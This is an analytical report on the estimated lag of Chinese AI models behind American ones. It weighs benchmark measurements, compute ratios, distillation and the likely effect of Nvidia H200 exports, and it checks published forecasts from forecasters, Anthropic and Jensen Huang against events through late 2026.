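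DeepSeek-R1's estimated lag depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI gives R1, released in January 2025, 139.3 points, between OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 and its successor o1 at 142.7. R1 came out four months after o1-mini and one month after o1. A straight line drawn between the two American models puts it three months behind. scaling01 prefers fitted lines because counting from the higher-scoring model understates the lag and counting from the lower-scoring one overstates it.

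The measured gap also depends on the date. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3, between two American models from that spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and was three to four months behind. In December DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly lower and was about eight months behind, because Chinese scores had barely changed while the best American scores had risen.

A single score is also uncertain. The range for the Qwen3 model is 141.9 to 148.4, or roughly three points either way. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points correspond to nearly three months. Sales at the cap would have added 1.3 to 2.3 months, or 1.5 to 2.7 points. That gain would be too small to detect reliably in one model's score, and the gain of a week or less from the delivered chips would be far harder to detect.

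The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school testing. It treats models as pupils and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It gave each of the five subjects equal weight and chose the benchmarks before it had results. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated gap by six months, far more than any plausible effect of the H200 sales. CAISI's figure is more reliable because its tests included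 some that neither company could have trained on.

Several measurements from later in 2026 show a shorter gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on cybersecurity tasks. That comparison gave a narrower range than the six to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, results for Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fit the new range. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a cybersecurity figure for GLM-5.3 from October.

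| Measurement | Models that trail | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all benchmarks, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, five subjects, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, all benchmarks, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, overall capability, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity, quoted by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
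| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure covers *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Many of the leading ones are Chinese, but open-weight models and Chinese models are not the same group. The four-month lag corresponds to a gap of eight ECI points. At the usual 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months, so the American frontier must have been advancing faster than usual in early 2026. Faster progress at the frontier can shrink the lag in months even when Chinese models are no closer in ability.

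### Why a large compute gap goes with a short lag

Among recent estimates, Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American compute advantage at about sevenfold, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at ninefold. The original formula converts a fivefold gap into 13 months and a tenfold gap into 19. Most of the measured lags are at most half as long as the formula gives.

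One reason is that no company has its whole country's compute. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that the United States had five times as much AI compute as China, but that Google, probably the company with the most compute, had only about 15% of the world's total. OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, while all Chinese companies together had 2.8 million, counting what they rented abroad.

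How concentrated each country's compute is therefore matters. In the scenario, China pools its chips in one national project with 10% of the world's compute, and the leading American project has 15–20%. The American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, which the formula converts into a lead of 3.4 to 5.8 months. The scenario's own figure is three to six months.

But China has not pooled its chips in this way, and some gaps between individual companies are larger than the national one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Z.ai spent $216 million in the 12 months to mid-2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the 12 months to September 2025. A 23-fold gap in compute between OpenAI and Z.ai would imply a lag of more than two years, but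 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind in 2026. The national ratio is therefore a poor guide because compute is divided among companies, but that division cannot by itself explain the short lag.

Most compute goes to work other than training the final model. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Serving users takes additional compute. Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' spending from their stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each model needed.

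A company with far fewer chips can therefore still complete one competitive training run if it gives up other things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product, but it makes fewer kinds of product and reaches fewer customers. On this view, a shortage of chips mostly limits how many Chinese companies can compete, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can offer them. The frontier lag doesn't measure these effects because it is based only on the best model.

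A follower could save even more by learning from the leader which experiments to skip. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Leaving out MiniMax's video models would also reduce its share, to at least about 12%. Three companies are too few to show whether followers do save this way.

### How much copying contributes

Chinese developers also spend less compute on their final runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 16 times as many. That gap would put Kimi almost two years behind by the original formula, but Kimi's score matched those of American models from about seven months earlier.

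Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways in which a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute could make up the difference:

- **Inventing better methods.** Chinese researchers have produced important ones, but testing a method at scale takes compute, so companies with more chips are probably better at this too.
- **Reproducing the leaders' methods.** Academics came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less compute. American companies can copy Chinese methods as well, which limits the advantage.
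- **Training on the leaders' outputs.** Developers call this *distillation*. It helps the follower more than the leader, and the newsletter considers it the most convincing explanation of the three.

The evidence for distillation is mixed and comes from only a few cases. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token and scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics test. A model with 32 billion weights trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distillation therefore works well when the two models are of similar size and badly when the new one is much smaller. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, using a process that included distillation. From such cases, Epoch AI tentatively infers that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

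Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

The next table shows how much of Kimi's position these savings could explain. It uses the 16-fold gap in training compute, the threefold yearly gain from algorithms and an illustrative threefold saving from distillation.

| Assumption about Kimi K2 Thinking | Lag |
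|---|---|
| Its methods are as old as the models it matches | 23 months |
| It has the newest methods | 13 months |
| It has the newest methods and saves threefold through distillation | 8 months |
| Measured by ECI score | 7 months |

The close match between the last two rows is partly luck, because both factors of three are rough and the GPT-5 estimate could be far off. But the calculation shows that moderate savings, without a secret breakthrough, are enough to explain how Chinese developers could be seven months behind with a sixteenth of the training compute.

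If this explanation is right, the lag also depends on whether Chinese companies can keep using American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly distinguish capabilities that China develops itself from those it derives from the United States. They put distillation in the second group, along with smuggled chips, and consider it especially important because American companies could act against it. Doing so may be difficult. After Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on distillation in 2026, many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals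 Crack Down*.

Exports and distillation also affect each other. A developer that collects text from an American model still needs chips to train on it and to run the large amounts of reinforcement learning that reasoning models need, and extra H200s would help with both.

### When the formula is too high or too low

The estimates for China as a whole assume that the leading Chinese developer's compute grows by the same percentage as the country's. A company's gain depends on how many chips it had before and how many it receives. Suppose a developer has 200,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent each received by August would move such a company forward by 12 days. The 75,000 that King gives as the licence limit would move it forward by 2.7 months. A company that started with 20,000 H100-equivalents would gain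 13 months from the same 75,000 chips. The national estimates can therefore miss large gains by a small developer, but it would have to catch up with the Chinese leaders before its gain reduced the frontier lag.

Losing compute has a similar effect in reverse. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The formula gives a six-month delay for a company that loses half its compute.

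Pooling the chips would have the largest effect. If one developer had put all 80,000 delivered H200s in a single cluster and run them at a quarter of their rated FP8 speed, it could have performed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is 20 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the largest Chinese training runs of 2025. The formula converts a 20-fold increase in training compute to about two years.

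The chips still would not have brought China two years closer to the frontier. Chinese companies already had 35 times as much compute at the end of 2025 and had not run anything close to that size. They would have needed more data, months of experiments to find a recipe that works at that scale, and a way to keep serving their customers in the meantime. However, a small shipment can matter more than its share of the stock if a government or a company concentrates it on one project.

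The following table changes one or two assumptions at a time for 890,000 H200s.

| Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|
| Original formula, with the whole stock and g = 4.2 | 2.3 months |
| Frontier training compute grows sixfold a year | 1.8 months |
| New models appear nine months after the chips | 1.7 months |
| Chinese developers have the newest methods | 1.3 months |
| Newest methods, and models appear nine months after the chips | 1.0 months |
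| Frontier training compute grows threefold a year | 3.0 months |
| Chinese-made chips are no use for frontier training | 3.2 months |

If frontier training compute grew more slowly, each shipment would add more months, because the frontier would take longer to grow by the same amount. Some slowing is likely. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past scaling to longer training runs, and expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Anthropic's and OpenAI's use of AI chips has also been growing faster than the total supply, which can continue only until they use most of it. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If frontier training compute grew at that rate, the gain from sales at the cap would rise to three months.

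The row on Chinese-made chips is an extreme case based on DeepSeek's failure to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascends. It leaves out all 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestic chips, so the H200s make up a larger share of what remains. The true gain is below 3.2 months because domestic chips can still run models for users, which frees Nvidia chips for training.

Several assumptions make the formula's estimate too high. It counts every H200 at full value, although Beijing wanted companies to keep most of them in Hong Kong, where there is too little power to run them. It doesn't subtract any smuggled, rented or Chinese chips that the H200s replace. And if companies used the new chips mostly to serve customers, Chinese products would improve but the frontier lag would hardly change.

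In the longer term, compute may add more to AI capability than its direct effect on training. Parrack argues that as AI gets better at research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Extra chips would then speed up the discovery of new methods, which the formula treats as independent of compute. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. The effect would also increase the advantage of American companies, which have many more chips to use this way.

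The delay between delivery and a finished model reduces the gain from a single shipment. Epoch AI assumes that one or two quarters pass between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre, and a training run might take another three months. China would keep acquiring chips from other sources during that time. If those sources supply 1.58 million H100-equivalents a year, the stock without H200s reaches about 4 million after nine months, and adding 890,000 H200s then gains China 1.7 months instead of 2.3. After two years the gain is 1.2 months. China could keep the larger gain only if the sales continued and grew with the rest of its supply.

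## What forecasters and officials have said in months and years

None of the main studies of the H20 and H200 sales estimates how many months the chips would add to Chinese AI capability. They give ratios of compute, percentages or years of chip production. Other published claims give China's current or future lag behind the United States in months, but they are not based on a particular number of H200s and also depend on smuggling, distillation and other factors.

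### Studies of the sales that stop short of months

IFP concluded from its compute ratios only that, without the sales, America would have a much greater capacity to train frontier models and serve users. IAPS expects exports at the cap to "seriously boost Chinese frontier AI capabilities", and McGuire wrote in January 2026 that the new rule would let China's AI industry "close the gap", but neither gives a date or an amount.

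CNAS comes closest to a claim about capability, since it considers 890,000 H200s enough to train models as good as the American frontier models of January 2026. This doesn't show how much sooner China would reach that level with the chips than without them.

Witnesses before Congress did not estimate the effect of the sales in months either. Matt Pottinger said in January that H200s would "supercharge" Beijing's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). In June, Feith (2026) told senators that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

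Analysts can count compute, but to give a figure in months they must also make assumptions about algorithms and how developers use their chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that compute should be the main unit for measuring the competition between the United States and China. It also warns that analysts tend to measure what is easy to quantify instead of what matters.

Two claims from November 2026 link restrictions to delays, although neither isolates the effect of the H200. Moonshot forecast that losing its overseas compute would at least double the time between its major releases. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a lag of up to nine months and blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. If nine months is the total lag, the three causes together would add about three months to the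 six that Western experts commonly estimate.

### McGuire's two to three years

McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide a "two-to-three-year boost," the longest estimate anyone has given for the H200 sales. The estimate refers to how much compute China could acquire, not how far its models would advance.

The same chips would gain China much less time at the frontier. They would roughly triple China's supply for the year. On McGuire's high production path, where Huawei doubles its output annually, production takes 19 months to triple. But McGuire also reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year, and at that rate it triples in nine months. The gain falls to about six months if the chips are compared with China's whole stock instead of one year's supply.

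A shipment measured in years of Huawei's growth also looks larger the more slowly Huawei grows. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory, Epoch AI's forecast implies that Huawei's annual output will grow by only about 60,000 H100-equivalents a year until 2028. Even the roughly 80,000 H200s that arrived in 2026 would then count as a 16-month boost, although they were worth about a week of frontier progress.

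McGuire separately predicts that the sales would let DeepSeek and others catch up on models "much more quickly", particularly if China concentrated the chips in a few places, but does not estimate how much more quickly.

### The AI Futures Project's three to six months

In 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast that China's AI capability would remain three to six months behind that of the United States through 2028. It based this forecast on each country's share of compute. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected those shares to last until 2027.

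Spending supported that expectation. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies, and the project estimated that export controls made Chinese companies' compute about 60% more expensive. They were therefore adding compute at a little under a sixth of the American rate (1 ÷ (4 × 1.6) = 0.16), which would slowly widen a fivefold gap.

The forecast lag is short because the project assumed that China would pool two-thirds of its chips. It also assumed that the pooling would be nearly complete by 2027 and that Washington would enforce its controls poorly. The project considered these assumptions generous to China.

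Epoch AI used customs records to estimate China's share of the world's compute at about 10%, which suggests a larger gap. If China pooled two-thirds of that, its national project would have 6.7%, compared with 15–20% for the American leader, and would be seven to nine months behind according to the formula. Adding the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad brings China's share back to about 14%, but Beijing could not easily move chips in Malaysia into a national project.

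Several readers objected that the forecast neglected Chinese talent. The AI Futures Project replied that new methods leak quickly between companies and countries, that America attracts researchers from around the world, and that a shortage of compute limits what researchers can achieve. In its model, a thousandfold increase in top researchers makes progress only 25 times as fast. It wrote that, by comparison, a Chinese advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

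That comparison understates the advantage. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and if each has the same proportional effect, one doubling speeds up progress by 38% and two by about 90%. The project's other two replies are stronger because they give reasons to doubt that China has such an advantage.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates what fraction of algorithmic innovations developers could have made under a cap on compute. It concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. But a developer with enough compute for any one of these experiments may not have enough to run hundreds at once, so more chips could still speed up the search for new methods.

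The AI Futures Project also claimed that a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to near zero by 2030 if Washington kept enforcing its controls poorly. With strict enforcement, it said, the United States would have a strong lead in 2027 and keep it until 2035 and beyond. The five years between 2030 and 2035 do not measure how far China would lag behind the United States.

The dates depend largely on when China can make its own chips in quantity. The project expected this to happen in the early 2030s under weak enforcement, and in the late 2030s if the United States also blocked key equipment and components. H200 sales would affect China's supply in the meantime, but the project did not estimate their effect.

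### Why earlier superhuman AI changes the stakes

The project's forecasts for AI itself have moved by more than the lag it predicted for China. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought such AI was likely to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

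The main reason was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate. If all the leading American developers moved at that speed, a six-month lag would represent as much progress as a one-year lag did before.

An earlier date also makes the chips that China already has or can import soon more important, because H200s delivered in 2026 would be running during the decisive period. In 2025 the AI Futures Project argued that Chinese factories could not expand fast enough to matter by 2027, and that slower AI progress would favour China by giving those factories time to grow. On that reasoning, the new forecast favours the United States. It also matters less under this forecast whether a lead ends in 2030 or 2035, because the decisive period may be over before either date.

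However, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps even the finished weights. Chinese developers who had only the recipe would still need enough chips to repeat the training. Stolen weights would give them the same model immediately, and their chip supply would determine how many copies they could run. Theft could therefore eliminate the frontier lag but still leave a large difference in national capacity.

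The same article calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If only American companies paused, each month of the pause would shorten their lead by a month, unless Chinese progress also slowed because there were fewer new American models to copy.

### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, describes two possible outcomes. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment, and prevents Chinese companies from using foreign data centres or distilling American models. As a result, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other outcome, these gaps in the controls remain, Washington allows more chip exports, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic estimated the American lead at the time of writing as "at least several months".

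Licensed chips are only one of several causes of the second outcome, and the paper gives no figure for how many chips there would be. Nobody can therefore attribute the difference between a few months and two years to the H200.

Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which the formula converts into a lead of 20 months. But Parrack estimates that the current advantage is already ninefold, which converts to 18 months, about three times the lag that Western experts estimate. Going from nine to 11 would add less than two months. Most of the longer lead would have to come from other changes, such as an end to distillation or American models speeding up American research, both of which the paper relies on.

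Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and Chinese developers have trained on its outputs. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among the American companies lobbying Washington to shut out Chinese models. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, cites the paper as an example of dogmatism, meaning unfounded confidence in opinions. That criticism applies more to the paper's figure of 12 to 24 months than to its account of smuggling, which draws on a federal prosecution and press investigations.

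### Huang's "nanoseconds" and the officials' months

Jensen Huang has rejected the idea that China is years behind. "Is it two years? Three years? Come on," he said on a podcast in 2025, adding, "they're nanoseconds behind us" (Windows Central, *They're nanoseconds behind us*). Tom's Hardware took him to mean chipmaking and noted that Nvidia hoped to ship H20s to China again. At a technology conference in Washington, he had earlier described China as "right behind" in AI (Cove, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*).

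In November 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that China "is going to win the AI race". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported that he issued a statement later that day saying China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". A month later, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chips. Such a lead in chips is compatible with a close race between models, but not with Tom's Hardware's reading of the podcast remark.

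To support these statements, Huang pointed to China's rapidly growing electricity supply, Beijing's energy subsidies for companies that run Chinese chips, and the prospect of 50 new AI regulations in American states. These could help China catch up, but they do not show how close its models are. Nvidia would profit if Washington concluded that export controls had failed.

Better evidence came in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence shortly after its release, according to the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Huang called Chinese models "excellent" that month. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record.

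A model's rank or percentage gap in score is not enough to determine its lag in months. On Epoch AI's index, 3% of a score of 150 is 4.5 points, or about four months at the usual rate of progress. The same 3% could represent much more time on a test where every leading model scores above 90%.

American witnesses and journalists mostly give figures close to the measured lag. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's top models trailed by "several months or more". At the same hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited Epoch AI's average of seven months. In September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months. The White House's 18-month figure refers to the age of chips, not a lag between models.

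Anthropic and Huang agree that Chinese models are close behind. Huang sees the short lag as a reason to sell chips, but Anthropic attributes it partly to smuggled chips, rented compute and distillation, and wants tighter controls. The length of the lag is not enough to determine which of them is right about its cause.

### Which claims can be checked

| Claim | H200s assumed | What it concerns | Position in December 2026 |
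|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire: boost of two to three years | 3 million in 2026 | National compute supply | Untested, because about 80,000 arrived |
| CNAS: enough to match the US frontier of January 2026 | About 890,000 | The best model a developer could train | A Chinese model came close without them |
| White House officials: 18 months behind | None stated | Age of the chips on sale | H200 about 18 months old when approved, about 30 now |
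| AI Futures Project: lag of three to six months through 2028 | None | Best model, with China's chips pooled | Measured lags of about four to eight months, without pooling |
| AI Futures Project: lead near zero by 2030, or lasting to 2035 and beyond | None | How long the national lead lasts | Too early |
| Anthropic: lead of 12 to 24 months, or a few months | None | Best models in 2028 | Too early |
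| Ahmed: lag of up to nine months | None | Best models | Too early |
| Huang: "nanoseconds behind" | None | Chips or AI in general | A figure of speech, too vague to test |

The CNAS claim is the easiest to compare with events. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 had already come close to the level of the best American models in January, though China had received hardly any licensed H200s. Chinese developers therefore didn't need 890,000 of them to get that close, although CNAS may still be right that this many would have been enough.

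The AI Futures Project's forecast of three to six months has been roughly accurate so far, although several measurements are slightly above its range. Its explanation has been less accurate, because China has not pooled its chips.

Since May 2026, Washington has restricted the use of foreign data centres, American companies have acted against distillation, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China. All three changes bring policy closer to the conditions under which Anthropic forecast a long American lead in 2028. If the restrictions hold and Chinese models are still about six months behind that year, Anthropic will have overestimated what such controls can achieve.
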